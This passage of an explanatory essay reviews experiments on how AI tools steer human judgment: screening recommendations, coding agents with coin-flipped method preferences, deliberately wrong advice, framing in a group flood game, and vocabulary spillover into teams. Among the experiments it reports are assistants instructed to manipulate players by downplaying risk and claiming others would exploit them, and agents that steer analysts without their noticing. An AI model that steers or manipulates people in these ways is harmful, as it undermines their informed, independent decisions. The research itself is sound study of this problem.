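*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on this first stage. In it, 228 people, each working alone, screened some of 48 applications, with about two and a half minutes for each. Each person was randomly assigned two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the application, or that recommendation with written reasons.

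People who could not see the AI's verdict agreed with it 54% of the time. Agreement was 73% among those who saw the recommendation and 75% among those who also saw the reasons. Most of the increase came from applications the AI had failed. People failed these 38% of the time without seeing the verdict, about 60% of the time when they saw the recommendation, and 65% when they also saw the reasons. For applications the AI had passed, agreement rose only from 78% to 88%.

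MIT Solve normally gives each application to two screeners, who meet only if they disagree. The experiment did not include these meetings, but its results give a rough idea of how AI could affect them. If two screeners judged independently at the rates above, and the AI had failed an application, both would reject it without any discussion about 14% of the time when working without AI and 42% of the time when shown the AI's recommendation and reasons.

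Some of the extra agreement probably arose because the AI's advice informed people. In a later analysis of 3,002 decisions, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) found that AI advice improved people's decisions, with or without reasons. Adding reasons made people more likely to comply but did not improve their decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a newer version of the research, only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions. The reasons led people to reject more applications that an independent expert panel would have kept.

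The extra compliance therefore looks more like steering than the effect of the plain recommendations does. It was also concentrated in subjective criteria, such as whether an application was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. When the AI failed an application on one of these, people followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. On factual criteria, such as whether the venture had a prototype, the reasons made no detectable difference. Lane and colleagues also found some signs that the reasons led people to reject promising but unconventional ideas, which a team is least likely to think of again by itself.

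Still, the experiment randomised whether people saw the AI's advice, but not which way the advice went. The researchers could fairly easily have varied the direction. GPT-4 gave each application a confidence score on every criterion, and the researchers set the pass mark at 75% because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half the applications. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary. With a lower threshold, the AI would have recommended passing some of the same applications. Showing "pass" to half the screeners of each borderline application and "fail" to the other half would have measured the steering effect directly.

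### Correlations across whole fields of research

Some researchers have studied whether scientists who use AI publish on a narrower range of topics. This evidence covers millions of papers, most of them by teams, but all of it is correlational. Scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may have been drawn to different topics anyway.

The largest of these studies is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), later published in *Nature*. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that used AI methods. They represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, and measured the range of topics by how wide an area a sample of papers covered. The papers that used AI covered a range 4.63% smaller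 than the others. The same pattern appeared in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields.

This is weak evidence about suggested focus areas. For most of the period, researchers used AI to analyse data with machine learning, not to suggest what to study. Hao and colleagues found that AI research was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, where such methods work. That fits Messeri and Crockett's warning, but having the data to answer a question is also a good reason to choose it. Hao and colleagues also say that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

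The result also doesn't show that science as a whole became narrower. Papers that used AI made up only 0.75% of the total, and their authors might have chosen equally popular topics without it. In other correlational work, *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also finds less varied topics among AI-based papers in most fields, while *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with more novel research. These findings are compatible, because a paper can combine ideas in a new way while addressing the same subject as many others.

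*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether papers became more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, as one might expect if chatbots were pulling scientists towards the same topics. Bekkerman and colleagues measured how much vocabulary pairs of papers shared, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics, the variety of topics hardly changed. Computer science had been narrowing since long before 2022, and the narrowing appears to have slowed slightly since 2021. Health and life sciences seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, largely because more papers contained the same standard statements about matters such as licensing and authors' roles. Most of that decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 of these stock phrases.

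This is a useful check on the more alarming claims, although it could miss a modest effect. Two randomly chosen papers have almost nothing in common, so a small shift towards popular topics would barely change the average. Research also takes time to publish, and many of the papers from 2023 and 2024 probably came from projects that began before their authors could consult a chatbot.

### Randomising the list

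None of these studies randomly varied which focus areas an AI tool suggested to teams and then recorded which project each team picked, so they do not measure how strongly the consideration mechanism affects that choice. The mechanism is still plausible, and the essay experiment supports part of it. Innovation Growth Lab's *Zooming in or panning out* describes a related pilot experiment that compares which solutions people select when AI advice about novelty and feasibility is shown together or in stages, while the projects on offer stay the same.

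Researchers could test on a large scale whether AI suggestions change what teams choose to work on. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, randomly selected half of 31,020 research papers that had recently appeared online and emailed their authors AI-written feedback. Over the next month, those authors posted 12.55% more revisions than the others. The absolute effect was tiny, about one extra revision for every 200 papers, but many authors may never have opened the email. Wang and colleagues also collected the authors' papers over the following year to see whether they contained more AI-written text. A similar mailing could suggest randomly chosen topics for follow-up research, and researchers could then check the later papers to see whether anyone took them up.

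The twelve-project example could be run as an experiment with teams. Each team would have access to short descriptions of all twelve projects, and its tool would suggest four at random. If the suggestions had no effect, a third of teams would choose a suggested project, even if some projects were far more popular than others, because chance would decide which ones were suggested. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 32 teams if the true figure were 57%, as in the example, or about 130 if it were 45%. Both are far fewer than the 700 groups needed to detect the wording effect in the previous section's invented experiment.

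A second set of teams could read all twelve project descriptions before seeing the tool's four suggestions. These teams would already know about every project, so if they still favoured the suggested ones, they would probably be treating the list as a recommendation.

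## Recommendations that lean one way

A list of suggested projects affects what a team considers. A recommendation goes further by favouring one of the options. Herdağdelen and colleagues measured the effect of this most clearly, in an experiment that gave 50 analysts, each working alone, an AI agent whose preferences depended on coin flips. According to Anthropic's own summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an AI agent. The experiment tested that assumption.

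### Four choices and a coin

The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs analysis code. They had to estimate from synthetic data how much an advisory programme improved productivity at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to extend the programme to every farm or end it.

To get an estimate, they had to make four choices about method. They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per dollar of operating costs. A programme that helps farmers grow more by spending more will look better by the first measure than by the second. They could compare advised and unadvised farms after adjusting for other differences, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. They could assess all the cooperative's members or only the enrolled farms. Finally, they could count every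 farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the follow rate for each choice. The steering effects calculated from these rates are approximate, because coin flips rarely divide 50 people into two equal groups.

| Choice | Follow rate | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | 92% | 0.84 |
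| Weighting of farms | 90% | 0.80 |
| Method of comparison | 82% | 0.64 |
| Farms covered | 81% | 0.62 |
| Average | 86% | 0.72 |

On average, the coin determined about 72 of every 100 choices, assuming nobody picked an option just to defy the agent. The effect also accumulates over an analysis. If each analyst's choices were independent, about 55% of analysts would have followed the agent on all four, compared with about 6% by chance.

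KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. Herdağdelen and colleagues think many of the analysts had no opinion yet when they heard the agent's. That would make the agent's preference a strong anchor, since these analysts had no view of their own to weigh against it.

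Some analysts stated an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. The difference, about 0.54, is the steering effect for these analysts.

That is lower than the average of 0.72, so the effect must have been higher where the agent spoke first. Assuming the agent agreed with half of the stated opinions, the follow rate is roughly 77% when the analyst spoke first and 89% when the agent did, which gives steering effects of 0.54 and 0.77. Having an opinion may therefore offer some protection, but not much. The comparison was not randomised, and analysts who spoke up early may have known or cared more about that particular choice. The switching figures also rest on only about 46 decisions, because the agent spoke first in 77% of the 200.

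### Why the final recommendation moved less

A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent favoured extending the programme or ending it. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The steering effect is 0.18, a quarter of the average for the choices about method.

With about 25 analysts in each group, a difference of 18 percentage points amounts to four or five people. TecnoAndroid reports that the result was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-tailed, which means they checked for an effect in only one direction and were easier to pass. The results are compatible with the final push having no effect or shifting the recommendation by 40 percentage points.

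Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the information the analysts had by then, which was an estimate of how much the programme improved productivity and a threshold of 3–4% set by the task. An analyst whose estimate is 7% has a reason to extend the programme that does not depend on the agent, and can see that an agent arguing against extension is contradicting the estimate. When the analysts were choosing between yield per hectare and yield per dollar, both measures were defensible and no figure on the screen favoured either.

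This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it by removing the threshold for some analysts. The recommendation also differed from the rest of the task in that it came last, after people had spent an hour with the data, and most obviously called for a decision. Some analysts made recommendations that their own estimates contradicted. The agent's leaning made this an estimated 23 points more likely, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.110).

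The figure of 0.18 measures only the effect of the agent's last attempt to persuade the analysts, so it doesn't show that they kept control of the decision that counted. The agent had already influenced the choices that produced the estimate. Suppose the programme raises yield per hectare by 6%, but yield per dollar by only 1% because advised farms also spend more. An analyst whose agent favoured the first measure ends up above the threshold, and one whose agent favoured the second ends up below it. Even if both then apply the threshold correctly and resist further argument from the agent, the first coin flip has determined what they recommend.

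Something like this seems to have happened. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the analysts' recommendations from the four leanings on method alone, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% is a rough figure, because the analysis was exploratory and the four leanings can combine in 16 ways, which leaves about three analysts per combination. But the direction is what one would expect if the leanings on method changed the estimates and the estimates drove the recommendations.

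A committee can easily arrange its work in the same way. Suppose the hospital committee insists on taking the final vote itself but asks its AI tool to work out how to measure waiting times. The tool might choose the average wait or the number of patients who wait more than six months. If the two measures favour different clinics, that choice may settle the vote before the meeting starts, even though the members would correctly feel that they had decided on the evidence.

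### What the analysts noticed

None of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent's preferences. They later recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they were not simply inattentive. But they could not easily know that they would probably have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way.

Although 77% repeated the agent's arguments, only 15% mentioned the agent. Some of the difference may have arisen without anyone trying to take credit for the agent's work, because people asked why they used difference-in-differences normally talk about the method's merits, not where they heard of them. An analyst who had picked up the same argument from a textbook probably wouldn't mention the textbook either. Still, a reader of the explanations could not tell how much the agent had contributed.

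The analysts' sense of ownership was also a poor guide to how much the agent had influenced them. According to Obozrevatel, the agent influenced the 52% who called the recommendation mainly their own about as much as those who gave the agent the leading role. Analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else, which suggests that following it did not feel like giving in.

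The Transmitter helps explain this by distinguishing between rejecting a bad suggestion, which takes knowledge of the subject, and noticing that one's own view of the problem has shifted, which takes a different skill that experts may lack. The analysts' training would have helped them catch an invalid method, but the agent could shift their view without proposing one.

### How far the result carries

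An effect of 72 points in 200 decisions is far too large to be due to chance, but it's unclear how well it applies elsewhere.

The most serious limitation is that the experimenters deliberately strengthened the agent's leanings. An ordinary agent might mention both options, or pick one without arguing for it. The experiment therefore shows the influence of an agent that argues hard for one option, and everyday influence could be a good deal weaker. However, the rule that the agent had to yield to contrary data could have lowered the measured influence, because the agent itself may have backed down in some of the 14% of choices that went against the coin.

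Ordinary agents do have leanings, however. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it any preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found similar regularities when Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked on a question about immigration that many human researchers had already analysed. The human researchers varied widely in which countries they included, while both agents settled on a narrower set. Claude Code also tended to put the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving into the same main model, which none of the human researchers had done. Overall, the two agents' methods resembled each other more than either agent's resembled the humans'.

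We do not yet know how strongly people follow an AI's leaning when nobody has amplified it. An experimenter could find out by assigning people to agents that each consistently favour a different method without being told to argue for it.

The participants may also have been easier to influence than the experts who would normally do such work. They knew how to analyse causes and effects but were new to farm advice, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. Someone who had worked for such a cooperative for ten years would probably have had an opinion about whether to give large farms more weight. The cooperative was fictional, so nobody would lose a programme they relied on if an analyst agreed too quickly. The study used one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8.

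The 11 less experienced people who chose to work without the agent took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used it, but their results don't show what the other 50 would have done unaided. This doesn't change the steering effect, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the agent pulled people away from the method they would normally have used or mostly supplied one where they had none.

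The analysts also had no colleagues who might have asked about the other option, or consulted the same agent and agreed. Some organisations may have little discussion to measure. In *AI can boost your business — or quietly make it worse*, Kim relays a friend's account of a chief executive who posts AI recommendations in the executives' group chat and tells them to plan accordingly. If the company usually works this way, the chief executive's tendency to follow the AI matters more than everybody else's.

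### Advice that is wrong

The analysts' agent made good arguments for defensible options, so it is hard to tell how much of its influence came from the arguments and how much from the recommendation itself. In the MIT Solve screening experiment, the recommendation alone produced most of the effect, and adding reasons raised agreement only slightly.

Another way to examine this is to give people deliberately wrong advice, since the advice itself contains no good reason to accept it. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments with 3,132 participants, released in July 2026 by Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi. People answered difficult questions and could always say they did not know. Some saw an AI suggestion, which was always wrong.

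Seeing a suggestion made people much less likely to say "I don't know". Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly, which makes carelessness an unlikely explanation.

These results suggest that recommendations influence people partly by supplying an answer when they have none. Using the answer on the screen is more comfortable than admitting to not having one. The analysts were in a similar position when the agent's input came before they had formed an opinion. A committee that doesn't know what to decide can postpone the decision or ask for more evidence. An AI recommendation might make it less willing to do either, though the five experiments do not show whether it does.

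The experiments also do not show that people were foolish to accept the advice. Suppose a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. Someone who is 20% sure of an answer should say "I don't know". If an AI they believe is right 80% of the time then offers an answer, they should give that answer and feel more confident. This strategy would have failed every time in the experiments, because the researchers made sure the advice was wrong. Varying how often the AI was right, and letting people learn its record, would show whether they were making a sensible bet or would have accepted almost any advice.

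### When following is reasonable

Judging whether a high follow rate shows automation bias requires knowing how much checking would have been enough. When an adviser is usually right, surprisingly little checking can be enough.

Suppose an AI tool gives a yes-or-no reading of 100 scans and gets 90 right. A doctor reviews them and overrules half of the wrong readings but also a tenth of the right ones. She corrects five mistakes and introduces nine, so 86 readings are now right. Her patients would have been better off without her review, even though she was five times as likely to reject a wrong reading as a right one.

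In general, if the tool is right with probability r, overruling it improves accuracy only when

P(reject | wrong) / P(reject | right) > r / (1 − r)

A doctor reviewing an AI tool's readings has to be more selective about rejecting them when the tool is more accurate. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the doctor must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong reading as a right one for the rejections to prevent more errors than they cause. If it is right 60% of the time, the doctor must be more than one and a half times as likely.

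The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they often overruled its confident predictions. Encouraging these radiologists to be more sceptical of AI could have worsened their performance.

Being selective matters more when advice is sound in general but does not suit everyone. Kim describes an experiment in Kenya in which researchers gave half of a group of small-business owners access to a GPT-4 adviser. On average, it had no significant effect on sales or profits. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained more than 15%, while those who were struggling lost roughly 10%. Successful and struggling owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but the successful ones acted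 on suggestions that fitted their circumstances, while the others tended to follow generic ones that cost money. The researchers did not assign owners to be selective, so the successful ones may have had other advantages, such as enough cash to carry out the advice properly.

An adviser's record also applies only to the kind of question it was earned on. Kim tells of a farmer in China who had received good AI advice on planting schedules and fertiliser and gradually stopped checking it. The farmer then sprayed a herbicide that the AI recommended and lost much of a sesame crop. Trusting the AI about fertiliser may have been reasonable. But a herbicide can destroy a crop in a day, whereas poor fertiliser would only have reduced the yield, and reading the label takes a few minutes. How much checking is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as how likely it is.

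Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, presents the analysts' case as something deeper than automation bias. Whether or not it is deeper, the usual account of automation bias does not cover it, because both options were acceptable and more checking would not have found an error. The inequality above does not apply either, because there was no wrong reading to reject.

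An agent's competence can nonetheless make people trust its choice between valid methods. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), two AI models reviewed analyses written by coding agents and judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound, compared with 86% in earlier work. The reviewers may share some of the agents' preferences. Even if the figure is right, it gives an analyst good reason to believe that the agent's method is valid, but no reason to prefer it to another valid method, which would have passed the same review.

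Following the agent saves time and does no harm when both options are valid and lead to the same recommendation. If they lead to different recommendations, the choice often depends on what the cooperative wants. Weighting farms by production measures the programme's effect on total output, while counting each farm equally measures its effect on the typical member. A cooperative of four large farms and two hundred small ones could reasonably care about either, and an agent's record of writing correct code doesn't show which matters more to the cooperative.

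Before signing an analysis, Turner, a data scientist, wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how other choices might change the conclusions. For the farm programme, that would mean also running the analysis with the other weighting. If the estimate stays above the threshold, the analyst can follow the agent without much worry. If it drops below, the cooperative's members have to answer a question that neither the analyst nor the agent can answer for them.

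## How an AI tool's framing and wording spread through a team

The hospital committee might ask its tool to describe the problem at the diabetes clinic rather than recommend a solution. The tool could write that 400 patients a year fail to attend appointments, or that the clinic fails to reach 400 patients a year. The number is the same, but the first version makes the patients seem responsible, and a committee that sees the problem that way may be less willing to spend money on it.

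Such a description could affect the decision in two ways. Its framing may change how much weight members give to facts they all have. Members may also repeat its wording to one another, so someone who never read the tool's text could pick up the phrase "fail to attend" from a colleague.

Researchers have studied framing and wording separately. The main experiment on framing measured the decisions of people who could not talk to each other, while the experiments on wording measured how people talked but rarely what they decided.

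### Framing a shared risk

Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, had 1,283 people play a game in groups of up to five. In each of five rounds, every player received ten tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund to prevent a fictional flood. Players kept the rest as earnings, but if the fund held fewer than six tokens per player, there was an 80% chance that everyone in the group would lose that round's earnings. Each player did best when the others contributed, but everyone did badly if too many players left the contributing to others.

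Each group was randomly assigned to a condition. In the control groups, players made one choice per round. In the other groups, players chose a contribution, faced an attempt to influence them, and then confirmed or revised their choice. In some of these groups, the attempt was a fixed message in favour of high contributions. In the rest, it was a conversation of at least 30 seconds between each player and an AI assistant that had information about the player's first choice.

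In half of the groups with an AI, the assistant encouraged players to contribute more, and in the other half it encouraged them to contribute less. In about half of each set, the assistant also tailored its arguments to each player's answers on a short test of how they like to divide money with others. For example, when encouraging higher contributions, it appealed to duty with cooperative players, and with more self-interested players it described the fund as insurance for their own earnings.

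| Condition | Average contribution (tokens) | Rounds in which the group reached the target (of 5) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| AI for higher contributions | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| AI for higher contributions, tailored | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| AI for lower contributions | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| AI for lower contributions, tailored | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

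Compared with the control groups, the assistants that argued for giving less lowered contributions by 0.68 to 0.89 tokens, while those that argued for giving more raised them by only about 0.3. The increase faded after the first round or so, but the decrease lasted the whole game. Møller and colleagues worry that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation.

A simpler possible explanation for the difference in size is that the assistants suggested changes of different sizes. The selfish assistant usually suggested giving two or three tokens less, while the cooperative one typically suggested giving only one more. Players moved by roughly 0.3 tokens in either direction for each token suggested, so assistants that suggested equal changes might have had effects of similar size.

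The difference in duration is harder to explain this way. Players saw the group's total after each round, so a low total may have discouraged even those who had resisted the assistant. The cooperative assistant also had less room to improve results, because the control groups already reached the target in 75% of rounds and tokens above the target gave no extra protection.

Small changes in individual contributions had a large effect on whether groups reached the target. Players gave an average of only 1.0 token more with the untailored cooperative assistant than with the untailored selfish one, and the difference was 1.2 tokens with the tailored assistants. But groups reached the target in 86% of rounds with the untailored cooperative assistant and 51% with the selfish one. If reaching the target counts as the group's choice, that is a steering effect of 0.35, compared with 0.43 for the tailored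 assistants. The effect was large because groups normally finished close to the target. Five players who each give the control group's average contribute 31.5 tokens, just above the 30 they need. With the untailored selfish assistant, they contributed about 28.

Players with selfish assistants also earned 21–28% less than the control group, even though the assistants recommended giving less as a way to earn more. A lone player who followed this advice might have earned more at the others' expense, but everyone in the group received the same advice, so there were fewer generous players to rely on.

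It is less clear how much of this was due to framing. All the assistants worked from the same rules of the game, but the selfish one also had instructions to play down the risk of a flood and to suggest to cooperative players that others would exploit them. Nobody knew what the others would do, so that suggestion went beyond a change of emphasis. Both assistants also suggested how far to change the contribution, and such a number may act as an anchor. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of a frame, a recommendation and some doubtful claims. The fixed message, which came without a conversation, left the averages almost unchanged.

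Tailoring the arguments comes closer to isolating the effect of emphasis, because the assistant's aim stayed the same while its arguments changed. Tailoring lowered contributions by a further 0.2 tokens when the assistant was selfish, but did not change the overall average when it was cooperative. Tailored arguments had a larger effect in the stock-ranking experiment, where people worked alone.

*The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, 2023) also found framing effects in an earlier experiment with 397 people, who each searched for the best settings on two dials. When an AI helper took over one dial, people who saw their scores as losses cut back their searching more than people who saw gains, and did worse than they had alone. But the task, not the AI, set the frame and the anchor.

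In the flood game, players could not talk to each other, so a frame could spread only through the group's totals. One player told the assistant that "since it was 31 last time at 8, 7 may still work". In a real committee, that player could have said this to the others, who might have agreed or pointed out that they were all planning to do the same.

### From the tool's words to the team's

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), previously titled *AI's Social Forcefield*, examines how an AI's vocabulary carries over into conversations between people. In the first experiment, 97 people each worked alone with ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. A hidden instruction made the assistant either warm and empathic or formal and tied to company policy. An experimenter who did not know which assistant each person had used then interviewed them face to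 face for about five minutes. The experimenter asked how a customer service team should handle complaints and did not mention the AI's language.

People discussing complaints will use words such as "response" and "issue" whichever assistant they had. To allow for this, Riedl and colleagues counted how many words in each remark had also appeared in the speaker's AI conversation. They then counted how many of the remark's words had been shown to a randomly chosen user of the other assistant, and compared the two counts. Some words appeared mostly with one assistant. "Sorry", for instance, appeared in 35 people's conversations with the empathic assistant but in only three with the formal one.

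Remarks shared an average of 3.00 words with the speaker's own assistant and 2.79 with the other (p = 0.0185). The difference remained when the researchers removed remarks that referred to the AI. In a model that accounted for speaker differences and remark length, people were 16% more likely to use their own assistant's words, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 36%. Riedl and colleagues put this at roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word remark, but the raw averages suggest closer to one extra word in every five remarks.

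The result is still notable because people carried the words into a spoken conversation with an interviewer when the AI was no longer present. It does not show that the words spread further, since nobody measured whether the interviewer picked them up. It also does not separate wording from content, because someone who says that a team should tell customers it is sorry may have picked up the AI's wording or may have decided that apologising is good policy.

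The same experiment also tested more directly whether people's views of the task had changed. Before and after using an assistant, they wrote down which strategies a customer service team should adopt. If the assistants had pushed people towards different strategies, the later answers should have been more alike among people who had used the same assistant. Riedl and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.442). The answers were short and varied a lot between people, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

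In their second experiment, 20 real teams of three or four people (69 people in all) spent 40 minutes working on a puzzle over video. They had to work out which patterns of gems on a treasure chest triggered which curse. An AI assistant called the Puzzle Master interrupted every few minutes with recorded clues. Each team was randomly assigned helpful or unhelpful clues and a human-sounding or robotic voice, with five teams in each combination.

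The researchers tracked how often team members used the assistant's term for something instead of another. They compared the change after each clue with the change over the same few minutes for things the clue did not mention. For the five curses, the share of mentions using the assistant's term rose by an average of 6 percentage points. It rose by 15 points when the assistant was helpful and sounded human, and hardly changed when the assistant was unhelpful and sounded robotic.

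One team called the gems "diamonds" all seven times it mentioned them in the first 15 minutes. After the assistant gave an unhelpful clue that mentioned "gems", the team used that word for all of its next eight mentions. The members soon suspected that the clues were misleading, but they had already adopted the term. Another team received helpful clues and trusted them, but kept saying "heartbreak" or "heart" for a curse that the assistant called "quadruple bypass".

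Citing cases like the first, Riedl and colleagues argue that people resist an unreliable assistant on important matters but still absorb its language for minor ones. The figures for minor terms only partly support this. Use of the assistant's term rose by about 11 points when the assistant was unhelpful but fell by 16 when it was helpful. It is not obvious why good clues would put people off the word "gem", and with ten teams on each side, the contrast could be partly due to which teams happened to be in each condition.

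The effect on attention was clearer. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, even when its clues were unhelpful. This may matter more for decisions than whether a team says "gem" or "diamond", because a team with 40 minutes loses time whenever it follows a bad clue. A committee whose tool keeps mentioning the eye clinic may likewise run out of time to discuss the diabetes clinic.

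The assistant also affected how much members agreed about their team's strategy, according to a survey after the task. That evidence is weaker because the analysis treated 69 people, rather than 20 teams, as the units of analysis. The researchers did not compare how much of the puzzle teams solved with each assistant, so the experiment cannot show whether any of these changes helped or harmed the teams.

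A similar change in vocabulary seems to be happening outside the laboratory. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examines whether words that language models overuse are becoming more common in people's own speech. It uses unscripted podcasts because an AI may have written a scripted talk. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that an analysis of 22 million words of such speech found people moving towards the models' vocabulary. This trend is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, since some of those words may have been spreading anyway. The 2026 overview also traces the models' overuse of these words to training on human feedback. If that is right, a tool can bring a distinctive vocabulary into a team without anyone deciding that it should.

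### When the talk changes and the decision does not

An AI that takes part as a team member can change the conversation more obviously. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 teams of two students and an AI with 37 teams of three students. The teams had 20 minutes to rank 15 items by importance for surviving on the moon or in a remote, cold place. The AI's messages were about three times as long as the students' and more repetitive. It often proposed a way to sort the items and then pressed its teammates to agree. Many of them gave short, passive replies. Some used it as a secretary to keep the list, or asked it whether an item was important.

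The AI may have influenced the ranking, but Choi and colleagues analysed what people wrote, not whether the AI had moved their rankings towards its own. A team that asks its AI to read out the list may be deferring to it or only using it to avoid typing the list out.

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, smaller experiment by some of the same researchers. They randomly assigned students to 16 teams of two people and an AI or 17 teams of three people. Each team had 18 minutes to discuss, by text, a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI talked the most and added the least new information. Students who worked with it responded less to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status than students in all-human teams.

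The teamwork consultant Graffius (2026) objects in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that two people may interact differently from three even without an AI. The experiment also used a single small model with one fixed personality, and a quieter AI might have done less damage. Graffius also raises the main limitation for the question of steering, which is that the experiment lacked a strong measure of decision quality. Members who stop responding to one another might fail to correct the AI's mistakes, but the experiment does not show that this happened.

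In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) studied 93 groups discussing whether a self-driving car should give priority to its passengers, to pedestrians or to neither. Some groups had three people. The others had two people and an AI that posed as a person and was either supportive or contrarian. With the supportive AI, people more often gave reasons for their claims and acknowledged their limits. The contrarian AI modestly widened the range of moral values that came up, and both kinds of AI kept the discussion closer to its topic. But changes in people's final choices depended mainly on their initial positions, not on which kind of group they were in.

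This is the best evidence here that an AI can change a discussion without much changing the outcome. It does not rule out that an AI with a preferred option would have steered these groups, because the two AIs differed in manner but not in which rule for the car they favoured. A supportive AI might also have strengthened whatever view its group already held, and those effects could cancel out across many groups.

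An AI that only facilitates can also change a group's discussion without clearly changing its decision. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, an AI facilitator got groups to share more information but had no significant effect on their final decisions.

| Experiment | Participants | Talk between people | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Møller and colleagues | 307 groups | Not allowed | Changed |
| Riedl and colleagues, complaints | 97 individuals | Changed | Not measured |
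| Riedl and colleagues, puzzle | 20 teams | Changed | Not measured |
| Choi and colleagues | 74 teams | Changed | Not analysed |
| *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* | 33 teams | Changed | No strong measure |
| Jin and colleagues | 93 groups | Changed | Little or no change |
| *Bringing Everyone to the Table* | 281 groups | Changed | No significant change |

A change in wording is most likely to affect a decision when the new word carries a judgement. A committee that starts to talk about patients who "fail to attend" has taken a position, perhaps without noticing, on whose fault the missed appointments are, whereas a team that says "gem" instead of "diamond" has not committed itself to anything. None of these experiments varied such a judgement in a tool's wording, tracked it in the members' conversation and measured their decisions.

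The hospital example suggests a way to test whether a tool's framing spreads through a team. A coin flip would determine which description of the missed appointments the tool gives, and only one member of each committee would see the tool's text. The others would receive the same figures in neutral words. After the discussion, every member would choose a project privately. If the choices of members who never saw the tool's text depended on the coin flip, the tool's influence must have reached them through their colleague.

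That alone would not show that the tool's wording influenced the other members, because the colleague might have changed their mind and argued for a different project in their own words. If the committees met by text, software could replace the tool's phrase with a neutral one in half of them before messages reached the other members. A smaller effect in those committees would mean that the phrase itself had caused part of the effect.

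## AI facilitators and summaries of the discussion

An AI facilitator chooses which remarks to repeat, which members to ask to speak, and when to check whether everyone agrees, even if nobody has told it to favour an option. Any of these choices can bring out a fact that nobody had mentioned, or give one member's opinion more weight than the rest.

Two experiments with similar tools seem to point in opposite directions, though neither result is clear-cut. Parisi and colleagues concluded that AI facilitators steered groups that were dividing money between charities, a task with no correct answer. Córdova and colleagues gave groups a task that did have a correct answer, choosing the best candidate for a job, and found that AI facilitators helped them choose correctly.

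### Dividing money between charities

Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran two experiments on groups of three. The experiments had 879 places, filled by 846 people because a few took part twice. In each of three rounds, a group saw three charities from a list of nine, and each member privately divided a budget among the three charities before and after a five-minute text discussion. The charities received $7,200 in real money, and groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence over where it went.

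The smaller experiment, with 68 groups, compared three AI models that all had the same brief instructions. In the larger one, 225 groups each had one round without a facilitator, one with a summarising facilitator and one with a questioning facilitator, in random order. The summarising facilitator restated members' views and pointed out where they overlapped. The questioning facilitator stepped in when it detected a problem, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement. Both had instructions not to introduce their own ideas.

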